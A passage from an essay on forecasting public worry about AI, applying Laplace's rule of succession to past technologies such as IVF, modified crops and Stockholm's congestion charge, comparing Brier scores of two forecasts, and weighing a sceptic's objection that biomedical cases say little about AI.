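One case in six is about 17%, but six cases are too few to take that figure literally. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

Starting probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 25%

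That is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Two features of AI justify adjusting those odds. Far more people benefit personally from AI than from any technology in the table, which could reduce their worry. If this raises the odds by half, they become 1 to 2. But AI keeps changing, and people who have got used to today's systems may be facing much more alarming ones by 2031. If this halves the odds, they become 1 to 4, for a forecast of 20%. The sizes of both adjustments are guesses, and a forecaster who thought the benefits mattered more could easily reach 35%.

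Another forecaster might object to the list and count only things that people lived with. She would drop cloning and stem cells, which hardly anyone has dealt with in everyday life, and modified food in Europe, which soon became rare in shops. She would keep Australian IVF and American modified crops, and add Stockholm's congestion charge, which gained more than ten points of support after its trial. One success in three cases gives a starting probability of (1 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The same two adjustments reduce the odds to 1 to 2, for a forecast of 33%.

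Both lists are defensible, but they give forecasts 13 percentage points apart. If worry stays above 42%, the 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04 and the 33% forecast will score 0.11. If it doesn't, they will score 0.64 and 0.44. Anyone who draws up a list today already knows how the cases turned out and can pick the ones that give a convenient answer.

### Can five biomedical cases say anything about AI?

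A sceptic could reject the whole exercise because the five technologies in this history are all biological and each had a fairly narrow purpose. Unlike IVF or heart transplants, AI could threaten office jobs and help to design better versions of itself. It could also change how people earn a living and where they get their news, so the public that judges it in 2035 may be very different from the public that answers polls today. On this view, the 25% in the worked forecast is worse than no number, because readers could mistake it for evidence.

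The sceptic is mostly right about the numbers, but many of the old forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to biology. Pollsters got different majorities by changing a few words, people who approved of donation didn't register, and shoppers who had accepted a product they could refuse objected to one they couldn't avoid. These failures came from how people answer questions and make choices, and similar things have already happened with AI. Many Americans use chatbots while worrying about AI, they have voted against data centres they couldn't avoid, and Metaculus forecasters went wrong because of a survey's wording.

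Forecasters who ignored the five cases would still be making comparisons. An expert who is sure that people will come to love AI is probably thinking of an earlier technology, perhaps the smartphone, and hasn't had to defend that choice.

The five past technologies provide no evidence about how well AI could persuade people to accept it, because none of them could talk to people. That evidence will have to come from AI. Researchers could measure people's views on a proposed use of AI, let some of them discuss it with an AI system, and ask everyone again a few months later. They would need to repeat the experiment whenever a much more capable system came out.
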